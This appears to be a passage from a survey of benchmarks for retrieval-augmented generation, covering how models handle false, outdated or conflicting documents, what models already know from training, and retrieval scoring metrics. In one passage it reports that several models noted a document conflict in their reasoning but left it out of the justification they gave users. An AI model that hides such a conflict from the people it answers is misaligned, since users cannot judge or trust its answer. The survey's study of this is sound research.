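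$$\text{Mistake Reappearance Rate} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\left[e_{ij} \in G_i \,\wedge\, o_{ij} \in A_i\right]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\left[o_{ij} \in A_i\right]}$$

In this formula, $e_{ij}$ is an edited word, $o_{ij}$ the original word it replaced, $A_i$ the words of the reference text and $G_i$ the words of the model's output. The published formula has $A_i$ in both places, but according to the explanation beside it, the edited word must appear in the output. For the science terms, edited and original words don't pair up one to one, so Liu and colleagues divide the rate at which edited words appear by the rate at which original words do.

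Llama 2 repeated 91.97% of the planted errors in its event paragraphs. This is hard to call a failure, because the task was to put a record into prose, and a person doing this would normally copy its contents.

### How many answers the models really knew

The Misleading Rate is meant to cover only questions whose answers the model knows. With two options, however, a model that knows nothing still gets half of them right. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, and that it knows a share $k$. Its closed-book accuracy is then

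$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

ChatGLM2 scored 61.41% on the events with no passage, which gives $k = 2 \times 0.6141 - 1 \approx 0.23$. About 23% of its answers were therefore correct from memory, and another 39% were correct guesses. These guesses make up $0.386 / 0.614$, or about 63%, of the questions in the denominator of its Misleading Rate.

The published rate of 80.87% therefore doesn't determine how often ChatGLM2 followed the edited passage on questions it knew. RECALL's figures fit any rate from about 49% to 100%. The rate would be about 49% if the model followed the passage on every question it had guessed, and 100% if it followed the passage on about 70% of the guessed questions.

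The assumption that guesses are right half the time is crude. ChatGPT replaced the event answers with unrelated values, and a model may be able to rule some of those out without knowing the event. Its guesses would then beat 50%, and it would know less than 23% of the answers. If it leaned towards the false options, it would know more. The problem is smaller on the science questions, where Llama 2's 75.36% implies that it knew about half the answers and that a third of the denominator was lucky guesses. RGB avoids the problem almost entirely, because a model has to produce the name Gurnah itself.

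Later researchers screen their questions more strictly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept a question only if all five of their models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, 86 passed both this filter and an earlier one for suitability. *FIDES* (2026) drops any question that the model gets wrong without documents, and missing knowledge was the most common reason for rejecting an item (38%). Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, have each model answer freely with no passage and tell it to abstain if it doesn't know.

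### Should a model override a false document?

RECALL's scoring presupposes that a model should contradict a false passage. The argument for this has five premises.

1. The person asking wants to know what is true, whatever the documents say.
2. The document states something false.
3. The model learned the true answer in training.
4. When the two conflict, the model can tell that its own answer is the more reliable.
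5. A true answer that contradicts the document helps the person more than a false answer that follows it.

If all five premises hold, the model should answer from memory. RGB and RECALL use documents deliberately made false, and they test the model's knowledge with closed-book questions, though RECALL's test is weak. The other premises are open to dispute.

Whether the user wants the truth about the world or the answer the documents support depends on the task. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 10,130 questions on altered tables, texts and knowledge graphs, and it counts answers based on the altered version as correct. In its example, the table entry for France leads to London, and an altered passage places London in the USA. A model must follow that chain to reach the expected answer,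 and it fails if it corrects the geography. *FIDES* applies the same rule to passages, including one that names the wrong British prime minister for 1953. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tells models that one event causes another, against what they know, and tests whether they can work out what would follow. RAGAS's faithfulness score also rewards an answer that repeats a false passage. A score for handling false documents therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test rewards following the documents or correcting them.

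Chen and colleagues object to their own test on the grounds that RAG isn't designed to correct errors in the documents, since people use it on the assumption that the model lacks the knowledge and depends on what the retriever finds. They kept the test because the internet is full of false news, and because models often followed false documents even when they could answer correctly without them. The objection is strongest for recent events, because a model with no training data on an event has little basis for rejecting a false passage about it. Lai and Huang tested models on events after their training data ended and found that, without a passage, they answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of questions correctly. Given a false passage about such events, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 92.0% of the time.

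The weakest premise is that the model can tell whether its memory or the document is right. In RGB's counterfactual test and RECALL's edited passages, every conflict between the two comes from an error planted in the document, so the model should always trust its memory. Neither dataset has an item in which the document is correct and the model is out of date. A model that ignored its documents would score 89% on RGB's English questions, about ten times what ChatGPT achieved. RECALL would partly expose such a model, which would score about 62% with true passages, compared with 96.59% for Llama 2. But RECALL's facts are historical events and definitions, so it would not detect a model that rejected a correct report of something new.

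A false document and an outdated memory look alike to a model, because in both cases the passage gives one answer and the model's memory gives another. Suppose a news assistant meets 100 such conflicts, and the document is right in 80 of them because the facts have changed. If the assistant always sided with memory, it would answer 20 correctly, but the same policy would earn the best possible score on a test in which the document is never right.

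A model could use a passage's source to decide whether to believe it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) proposes three rules for revising an answer. A model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, change it more when the new claim is closer to the truth than its own answer, and keep an answer that is already correct. Most of the 299 American language model users it surveyed agreed with all three. A model can directly follow only the rule about sources, because the other two require it to first find out what is true.

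Ashkinaze and colleagues then tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. Each model gave an answer, was told that a named news site had reported a different figure, and answered again. The size of the revision was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. The site's popularity had about twice as much effect, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at revising towards the correct answer but no better at weighing sources. Telling a model to rate the source before revising its answer helped somewhat.

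A model can also give its own answer and report the conflict. RGB prompts models to do roughly this, but RECALL's two options don't include it.

### Telling models what to trust

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues tried instructing the four models to ignore false information in the passage and trust their own knowledge. Average accuracy on the event questions rose from 14.17% to 16.67% when the edit had changed the answer, but fell from 90.80% to 86.59% when it had changed something else.

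The instruction backfired, for example, on a question about who judged Joan of Arc's trial. The passage had the wrong dates but correctly named the judge, Pierre Cauchon. ChatGLM2 chose Cauchon without the new instruction. With it, the model chose Jean d'Estivet, a name that doesn't appear in the passage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes a model rely less on the whole passage, including the parts that are right.

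On these averages, the instruction helps overall only if the error is in the answer itself in more than about 63% of faulty passages. That threshold doesn't account for any harm the instruction does when the passage has no errors. Liu and colleagues also tried DoLa, a method that compares the model's predictions at different layers as it generates text. DoLa improved accuracy but left the Misleading Rate for edited answers almost unchanged, at 83.52% against 83.45% on events.

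Lai and Huang repeated this kind of comparison in November 2026 with a better design. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, they had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer, and one that doesn't settle the question. Under the ordinary prompt, a model may use both the passage and its own knowledge, and must give the answer it believes when they conflict. Under a second prompt, Verify, the model must check that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or abstain.

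The events fall into two groups: those from before the models' training cutoffs and those from after. All figures are percentages.

| Model and events | False answer adopted, ordinary prompt | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, ordinary prompt | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before cutoff | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini, before cutoff | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
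| GPT-5.1, after cutoff | 92.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini, after cutoff | 80.5 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

On the older events, asking the models to check the passage made them worse with both false and true passages. A fluent false passage is sufficient and coherent, so it passes the check, while the models often abstained when the passage was true. o4-mini made both errors on a question about the America First Caucus, which two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, it abstained when the passage gave the correct name and adopted the false name, Freedom First Caucus, when the passage gave that instead.

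Most of the harm seems to come from the Verify prompt's instruction to treat the passage as the main source. Lai and Huang tested another prompt that gives the passage priority but doesn't ask for checking. On 902 of the recent questions, it raised the share of false answers that o4-mini adopted from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding the check lowered that share only to 95.6%. The prompts also differ in their wording, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of each instruction.

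A fourth prompt warns that the passage may be misleading and tells the model to put its own knowledge first. It resembles the instruction that Liu and colleagues tried, but it worked far better on these models. On the older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that Verify had led GPT-5.1 to give up, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model tested. But on the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. Relying on memory does little harm when the model's memory covers the event, and judging by date, that is true of all the older questions.

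The same model wrote the passages and did most of the scoring, and no person checked the verdicts. GPT-5.1 agreed with the model's verdicts on 92.0% of a sample of 200 responses. Scoring errors at that rate should not explain differences of thirty points or more between prompts, but they may explain differences of two or three points.

### When the document is right and the memory is old

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) test a case that RGB and RECALL do not. They gave models search tools and asked about 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and drug labels. When asked in August whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes and cited the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

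Such errors were fairly rare. With a fixed set of search results, the seven model configurations answered between 85.8% and 95.4% of open questions correctly. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when a model read only the search snippets, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. On 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b endorsed 8 outdated claims out of 49 even with the page in the prompt. These results suggest that most capable models will update their answers when they read the evidence, and that a policy of trusting memory would lose that benefit.

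Models also seem to resist documents about facts that change over time, even though their memory of those facts is the most likely to be out of date. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact changes over time is the most consistent sign that a passage will fail to persuade a model, ahead of how well known the fact is.

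*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open-weight models sometimes held both an old fact and its replacement, but answered with the old one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61–81% of such cases. Most of these benchmarks test a model's knowledge with a single closed-book question, which would count the newer fact as missing.

Documents also go out of date. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine that holds both old and new versions of each article. An answer earns 1 point if it is right, 0 if the model says it doesn't know, and −1 if it is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of three models, scored 51.7%. Adding an outdated passage beside a current one cut performance by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave today's date and the date of each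 document, and told the model to prefer the newest. The models did worse with only outdated passages than with no passages, because they stopped saying they didn't know.

A passage can also mislead without containing any error. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked who was US president on 11 July 2007 and supplied a passage about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. GPT-4o answered 71.95% of such dated questions correctly with no passage and 57.32% with a passage about a later date. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.02% to 1.42%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers that came from the misleading passage rose from 14.6% to 39.6%. Checking whether the passages were true would not have helped, because they were accurate but answered a different question.

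### Several sources and persuasive errors

RECALL gives a model one passage, so only the rest of that passage can contradict the error. Real searches return several sources, which often disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches return contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. The right response depends on why the sources disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a classification that separates outdated information from misinformation, and RGB and RECALL cover only misinformation.

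*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combines several causes of conflict in one dataset of 500 questions, RAMDocs. Each question comes with five or six documents on average, and most questions have more than one valid answer. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out 1998, which comes from an altered document. The number of documents supporting each answer varies, so a valid answer may appear only once. A model that sided with the majority would leave out the professor, while one that reported every claim would include 1998. The best ordinary RAG system, built on Llama 3.3 70B, answered 32.60% of the questions exactly right.

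The 2023 edits were also crude, because ChatGPT swapped in an unrelated club or date and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. Newer work uses plausible false evidence. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) compiled over ten million pieces of misinformation that differ in type, source and writing style. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more likely to accept a false claim and changed the advice it then gave.

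Luo and colleagues had a language model write convincing documents for wrong answers to exam questions, then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on them. In the multiple-choice version, the models usually chose the document's answer, even though each reliably knew the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. ChatGPT also tended to follow false documents in 2023, but the false documents are much better now, so comparing the two results can't show how far models have improved.

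Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document, and rated how plausible each document was. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to accept false medical evidence even when a separate detector had marked it as implausible in the prompt.

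In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Some answers, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, mentioned the conflict but still followed the document. RGB would count these as errors detected but not corrected, while RECALL would record only the wrong choice.

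## The test questions: their age, their form and what models already know

Because a model may answer from memory instead of from its documents, Chen and colleagues chose RGB's questions to suit each test. The tests of noise, refusal and combining documents need questions that the models cannot answer without documents, while the test of false documents needs questions that they can.

Memory can raise a model's scores on the tests of noise and combining documents, but it lowers the score on the refusal test, because RGB counts a correct answer from memory as a failure to refuse. A model that already knows who won the 2023 Super Bowl award can pass the noise test without finding the one useful passage among five. Its score then stays level as noise increases, which looks like robustness. It can also answer the two-year version of the question without combining documents. A newer model could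 therefore score higher than an older one on noise and lower on refusal, even if both handled documents in the same way.

Tests with false documents give distorted scores when models don't already know the answers, and RGB's threshold of 70% closed-book accuracy still let in some questions whose answers they didn't know. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) screens each question separately for each model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 first answered without passages, and only the questions a model got right counted afterwards, so later errors should come from the context. One false passage among three made both models give up correct answers more often.

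Age probably improves this part of RGB, because newer models are likely to know more of the answers.

### Dates that no longer protect the questions

Chen and colleagues used the "latest news" so that models would not already know the answers. Their published examples run from February 2022 (the Qatar Open and the Winter Olympics) to June 2023 (Apple's headset). Es and colleagues chose Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 for WikiEval, the small test set that accompanies RAGAS. *CRUD-RAG* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a large Chinese benchmark, uses news published after July 2023.

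Newer models have trained on later text. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) lists the cutoffs that developers report: January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. Even gpt-oss-120b, with a cutoff of June 2024, could have trained on the news in all three datasets. These dates are approximate. Claude's listed date is when its reliable knowledge ends, and its training data may include some later text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) provides a way to check such dates, using time-sensitive questions to locate the end of a model's training data.

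A cutoff shows only that a model could have learned the answers, so testers still need its closed-book accuracy. Chen and colleagues reported that figure only for the false-document questions. *Astute RAG* (2024), which introduces a method for combining a model's memory with retrieved passages, tested a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024), on RGB questions with only noise documents. Answering without documents beat ordinary RAG by more than 50 percentage points, so Claude's closed-book accuracy on these questions must have been above 50%.

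That experiment uses the same kind of context as RGB's refusal test, but *Astute RAG* counts a refusal as a wrong answer and treats the closed-book score as the level to recover. The difference hardly mattered when models didn't know the answers, but now they often do, so a tester has to decide whether to reward refusing or answering from memory.

Closed-book scores can also rise quickly on a fixed set of questions. *MatClaw* (2026) tested five models on the same 300 questions about pymatgen, a Python library for materials science. Without documents, Gemini 2.0, from February 2025, answered 76.3% correctly, and Gemini 3.0, from December 2025, answered 90.0%. Retrieval still raised Gemini 3.0's score to 98.7%.

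On other questions, retrieval helps little or lowers accuracy. In *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (2024), GPT-4o answered 93.4% of the medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correctly with no documents. With documents, it scored between 88.3% and 90.1%. But on PubmedQA, which asks about research findings, its score rose from 52.6% to 71.2% with the best retrieval setting. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) reports small and inconsistent gains across several biomedical question sets, and often lower scores for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

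A small gain from retrieval can mean that the model already knew the answers, the retriever found poor passages, or the model read good passages badly. Telling these apart requires at least one more test condition.

### A comparison of three conditions

Tang and colleagues cite the FRAMES benchmark as an example of comparing closed-book, retrieved and gold-evidence answers. Suppose a tester asks a system the same 100 questions under each condition, then replaces the generator with a newer one and keeps the retriever. These invented figures are counts of correct answers.

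| Generator | No documents | Retrieved passages | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| Newer | 85 | 91 | 95 |

With the older generator, retrieval added 18 correct answers and gold evidence added 30. The 12 answers between them are the cost of imperfect retrieval. The other 10 questions went wrong even with the right passages, so the fault lies with the generator, or with the question or its reference answer. The share of the possible gain that the retriever delivered is

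$$\frac{A_{\text{retrieved}} - A_{\text{closed}}}{A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{closed}}} = \frac{78 - 60}{90 - 60} = 60\%$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy under that condition. For the newer generator it is (91 − 85) / (95 − 85), also 60%. The headline score rose from 78 to 91 although the retriever was no better, because the newer model knew more and read somewhat better.

The newer generator also makes retrievers harder to compare. A better retriever that delivered 70% of the possible gain would have added three correct answers with the older generator, but only one with the newer. On 100 questions, a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

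Totals also don't show what happens to individual questions. Suppose the older generator got 54 questions right both with and without retrieval, 24 only with it, 6 only without it, and 16 neither way. Retrieval then corrected 24 answers and turned 6 from right to wrong, for the net gain of 18. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports these changes for a version of GPT-3 on questions about people, places and other entities. Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong. The top retrieved passage contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but only 14% of those it turned wrong.

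The comparison doesn't show where the model got its answers to the 54 questions. It could answer them without the passages, but it may still have taken the answers from the passages when it had them. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval with a gain on a question only if the model could not answer correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. The 24 rescued questions meet both conditions if the model's answers are stable from run to run. *In RAG We Trust?* reports a small test of one model in which two runs of the same prompt gave identical wording 88.4% of the time, but only one answer in 147 changed between right and wrong.

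Prompts can also distort the comparison. In the same test, the model did about six points worse with clean retrieved passages than with no documents. The closed-book prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, while the other prompt allowed only the context. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Most of the lost answers were therefore lost because retrieval missed the answer and the prompt told the model not to use its memory. A prompt that allowed both sources might have kept them.

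### Removing or contradicting the evidence

A tester can change the evidence to find out where the 54 answers came from. CounterMem, a 2026 method that Tang and colleagues describe, keeps the system fixed and either removes the retrieved evidence or supplies evidence that contradicts it, then checks whether the answer changes.

Removing the passages shows whether the model needs them, but not whether it used them, since it may give an answer from the passages that it could also produce without them. Altering the passages to contradict the answer tests use more directly. If 40 of the 54 answers changed to match the altered passages, the model was taking at least those answers from its context. The other 14 are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the passages, or it may have detected the error and rejected it, a difference that matters to a user worried about false documents.

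*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) applies the same idea to individual passages by removing, replacing or duplicating them one at a time. This can identify the passage that an answer depends on, but the result is harder to interpret when several passages contain the same answer. If all five of RGB's passages name Mahomes, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, even if the model read all five.

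Citations are a weaker check. Tang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage for something it already knew, so an accurate citation doesn't show that the answer came from the passage.

Old benchmarks can also be reused if their passages are changed to contradict what models know. *LastingBench* (2025) finds the part of a passage that a question depends on and rewrites it in this way. It generates several versions and chooses among them using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. A model that relies on memory then gives the old answer, which is now wrong. One dataset in *FIDES* similarly replaces the answer in a Wikipedia passage with a plausible alternative of the same type, such as one person for another.

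Like other tests that reward following altered documents, a rewritten benchmark measures how closely a model follows its context, not how accurate it is about the world.

### Invented and refreshed collections

Invented documents avoid the conflict between memory and evidence, because a model cannot have learned facts about people and events that do not exist. However, scores on them are hard to compare with scores on real documents. If a model scores 80% on real documents and 65% on invented ones, the 15-point gap could come from memory or from the invented documents being harder. *MemoReason* (2026) notes that some earlier studies compared an invented dataset with an unrelated factual one, and that others regenerated passages in ways that could move the evidence or change the reasoning. *MemoReason* fills the same templates with real and invented details, so the document structure and the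 logic of each question stay the same. Models still did worse on the invented versions, which suggests that memory helps even when the answer is in the document.

Refreshed collections use real facts that are too new for the models to know, which can make retrieval appear more valuable. The system in *HiFi-RAG* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 models, whose knowledge ends in January 2025. Web documents improved its score by 16.3% on an existing question set and by 44.16% on questions about information from after February 2025.

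Models can answer some questions about new facts without search. On the recently changed facts that Walters and colleagues collected, GPT-5.6 Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right (23.3%) without it. The researchers use this figure to estimate how much a model can infer, for instance by guessing an expected successor. *XRAG* (2025) aimed for questions that models could not answer from memory, and every model it tested stayed below 16% without retrieval. People who read the supporting articles scored 85%, well above the best model with the same articles, so the questions are also hard enough to compare how well models read.

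Building such a collection has become cheap. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source and uses a language model to check that the source supports each sentence. It then turns the sentence into a small graph of facts and hides one item, which becomes the answer. Producing 1,838 questions this way with GPT-4.1-mini took 16 hours and cost about $18. Human reviewers approved 189 of 200 sampled questions.

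Recent articles can contain old facts. One question from Do and colleagues is who was the most successful coach of the Mississippi State women's soccer team from 2019 to 2024. The question includes a recent win record, but a model trained in 2022 could answer correctly if it had learned that James Armstrong was the coach.

The collection also goes out of date. Do and colleagues used articles from 2024 and 2025 in a copy of Wikipedia dated 29 September 2025, a month after GPT-5.4's reported cutoff. GPT-5.4 could have learned most of that material, so a fair closed-book test of it already needs a newer edition. But each new edition has different questions, so scores on different editions can't be compared directly. To track progress over several years, testers would have to rerun the older systems on every new edition.

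### Tasks other than short questions

The four 2023 tools rely heavily on short factual questions, apart from RECALL's writing task. RAGAS and ARES can score other kinds of output if a user supplies them, but most of the evidence that their scores are accurate comes from question answering.

Lyu and colleagues argued that settings that work well for question answering may not suit other uses. They also found that existing benchmarks mostly tested the language model, or tested the retriever only on questions that need a lot of knowledge, and neglected how the collection is built. They sorted the uses of RAG by the four basic operations on stored data (create, read, update and delete) and built a task for each.

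| Task | The system receives | The system should write | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation ("create") | The first half of a news article | The second half | 10,728 |
| Question answering ("read") | A question that needs one, two or three articles | The answer | 9,580 |
| Correcting errors ("update") | A news text with mistakes | The text with the mistakes corrected | 5,130 |
| Summary of several documents ("delete") | One sentence naming an event | A short account of the event | 10,728 |

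All four tasks draw on a searchable collection of 86,834 documents. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote a reference summary of one article. Lyu and colleagues then added related reports to the collection and removed the original article, so the system has to rebuild the account from other coverage. For questions about several articles, GPT-4 identified what the reports shared and where they differed before it wrote a question. People reviewed a fifth of the questions and found that 5.8% of them needed changes.

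In CRUD-RAG's correction task, the user's text contains an error and the system should rely on the retrieved documents to correct it. RGB's test does the reverse, putting the error in the documents. One CRUD-RAG text says that China and Saudi Arabia have had diplomatic relations for 25 years, and a retrieved report gives the correct figure, 26.

Because a long answer rarely matches a reference word for word, Lyu and colleagues added a measure called RAGQuestEval. A model writes questions about the key facts in the reference text, then tries to answer them from the system's output. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $Q_a$ the subset that the output can answer,

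$$\text{recall} = \frac{|Q_a|}{|Q|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} \text{F1}\left(a_q, r_q\right)$$

where F1 measures the word overlap between the answer $a_q$ from the output and the answer $r_q$ from the reference. In their example, the output answers two of three questions, one fully and one half right, so recall is 2/3 and precision is 0.75. The published precision formula divides by all three questions, which would give 0.5, but the explanation and the example both leave out unanswerable questions.

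Their experiments with GPT-3.5 support the objection about settings. They gave the model the same amount of text either as 16 chunks of 64 tokens or as 2 chunks of 512. The larger chunks raised recall from 23.39% to 28.27% on continuations and from 47.95% to 57.38% on three-article questions. But for correcting errors, BLEU (a measure of word overlap) fell from 34.20 to 30.35. On one-article questions, recall peaked with chunks of 256 tokens. A developer who tuned a system on simple questions alone would therefore choose chunks too small for the harder tasks. But three-article questions are still question answering, so part of the problem is how simple the usual questions are.

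Other differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Lyu and colleagues noted that an embedding model that ranked last on a general retrieval benchmark did best at correcting errors, but it led by less than half a BLEU point.

The continuation task also has a weak reference. A journalist could continue the first half of an article in many reasonable ways, but outputs are scored only against the original continuation. GPT-4 reached a precision of 30.34% on continuations and 71.24% on summaries, and the gap probably reflects how open-ended continuation is as well as how difficult it is. Lyu and colleagues left both tasks out when they measured retrieval accuracy, because neither has a clear set of correct passages.

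They also ran two models released in 2024 and concluded that the benchmark was still challenging, because GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4. The similar scores don't show whether the questions are still recent enough to keep models from already knowing the answers, since GPT-4o could have relied more on memory and less on the retrieved text. Like Do and colleagues, they planned for the questions getting old, and they can rebuild the dataset from new articles because news is easy to collect.

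### Public collections and private uses

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues found that researchers still tested agentic systems almost exclusively on six sets of questions, including Natural Questions and the multi-step set HotpotQA. They identified three mismatches between these questions and the work RAG is meant to do.

The evidence for each question is only a sentence or two, so these sets mostly test finding and joining a few passages. The material also fits in a modern model's context window. In comparisons, models that read all of it directly beat RAG by 3.6% to 13.1% on average, though at a much higher price. The collections are public and older than the models, so part of each score comes from what the models memorized in training. Because the collections never change, the tests don't measure whether a system keeps its index up to date.

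RGB, which isn't among the six sets, also uses short evidence and ageing public sources. It has no index to maintain because the testers supply the passages. CRUD-RAG has a searchable collection and longer outputs, but its news is also public, and its collection changes only when someone rebuilds it.

Tang and colleagues call for a benchmark with a private or growing collection, evidence that takes more than one search to gather, and controls against leaks. They describe the existing benchmarks of this kind as small. Private documents, such as a company's files, would protect against memory better than a date can, but once researchers publish them, later models can train on them. *LLMLagBench* keeps its questions secret for this reason and offers evaluations on request. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes like the misplaced passages that Chen and colleagues had to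 correct in RGB.

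## Retrieval accuracy and what generation-only scoring leaves out

A benchmark can't measure a retriever it doesn't run, even if the benchmark's questions are new or private. Suppose two companies build question-answering systems with the same generator. One company's retriever finds a passage containing the answer for 90% of questions, and the other's does so for only 50%. If the generator is right 95% of the time when it has such a passage and always wrong without one, the first system answers about 86% of questions correctly and the second about 48%. Both would get the same score on RGB or RECALL, because the testers choose the documents and neither company's retriever runs.

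### The case for choosing the documents

Generation-only scoring makes generators easy to compare. If one model beats another on the same five passages, the difference comes from the models. Testers can also control the noise, as RGB does with its noise ratio.

Refusal is especially hard to test with a live retriever, because a refusal is correct only if no document contains the answer, and the tester would have to check the whole collection to be sure. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, faced this problem with a tool that writes test questions from a company's own documents. They run the retriever for most questions, but for unanswerable ones they skip it and give the generator passages already labelled irrelevant, because checking the whole collection would take too much work.

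But this design leaves more than the retriever's accuracy unmeasured. The RGB team removed questions that would be hard to answer with a search engine, which are the ones where a good retriever would most clearly outperform a bad one. The benchmark also doesn't test choices of chunk size, embedding model or number of passages, although Lyu and colleagues found that larger chunks alone raised recall on three-article questions by more than nine points.

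### Three ways to score a ranking

MultiHop-RAG includes gold evidence, so a tester can score the retriever by itself. Tang and Yang use three measures, each calculated on the first $K$ passages the retriever returns.

One of their example questions asks which of Google, Apple and Nvidia reported the largest profit margins for the third quarter of 2023. It needs three passages, one about each company. Suppose a retriever puts the Google passage at rank 2, the Apple passage at rank 5 and the Nvidia passage at rank 14. For a single question, the measures are

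$$\text{Hit@}K = \frac{|G \cap R_K|}{|G|} \qquad \text{RR@}K = \frac{1}{r_1} \qquad \text{AP@}K = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,p_k \in G\,\right]$$

where $G$ is the gold evidence, $R_K$ the top $K$ passages, $p_k$ the passage at rank $k$, and $P(k)$ the share of the first $k$ passages that are gold. The rank of the first gold passage is $r_1$, and RR@K is 0 if no gold passage reaches the top $K$. MRR@K and MAP@K are the means of RR@K and AP@K over all questions.

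| Measure | Calculation for this ranking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@4 | 1 of 3 gold passages found | 0.33 |
| Hit@10 | 2 of 3 gold passages found | 0.67 |
| RR@10 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| AP@10 | (1/2 + 2/5) / 3 | 0.30 |

Hit@K here means the share of gold evidence found in the top $K$, which many researchers call recall. Others use "hit rate" for a looser measure that equals 1 if any gold passage appears. This ranking would score 1 on the looser measure, although nobody could answer the question without the Nvidia figure. RR@K has a similar weakness because it ignores everything after the first gold passage.

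Tang and Yang describe MAP@K only as average precision in the top $K$, which could also mean the fraction of the top $K$ passages that are gold (here 2/10). Their answerable questions have about 2.7 pieces of evidence each, so that fraction could hardly exceed 0.27 at $K = 10$. They report values up to 0.4795, so they presumably used the rank-weighted formula above.

### How Tang and Yang built MultiHop-RAG

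The collection contains 609 English news articles published between 26 September and 26 December 2023, after the training cutoffs of ChatGPT and Llama 2. A classifier picked out factual sentences to serve as evidence. GPT-4 rewrote each one as a self-contained claim and named its topic and main entity, and another model checked that the claim still matched its source. Tang and Yang then put claims that shared an entity or topic into groups of two to four and had GPT-4 write a question that used every claim in the group.

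One group is about the US Federal Reserve. An article in *Fortune* said that officials had to raise interest rates aggressively after years of booming home prices, and one in *The Sydney Morning Herald* said that the next decisions would depend on incoming economic data. The question asks whether the first article links the rate rises to past conditions while the second links future decisions to new data, and the answer is "Yes".

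| Type of question | Number | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | The entity that the claims share |
| Comparison | 856 | Usually "yes" or "no" |
| Temporal | 583 | "Yes", "no", or a word such as "before" |
| Unanswerable | 301 | "Insufficient information" |

Of the 2,556 questions, 1,078 need two pieces of evidence, 779 need three and 398 need four. To create the unanswerable ones, Tang and Yang used made-up news sources and entities outside their list of shared entities. They reviewed a sample of the questions by hand and used GPT-4 to check every question.

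To test retrieval, they cut the articles into chunks of 256 tokens and compared eight embedding models on the answerable questions. They also tried a reranker, a second model that re-scores and reorders the top 20 chunks. These are five of the eight embedding models.

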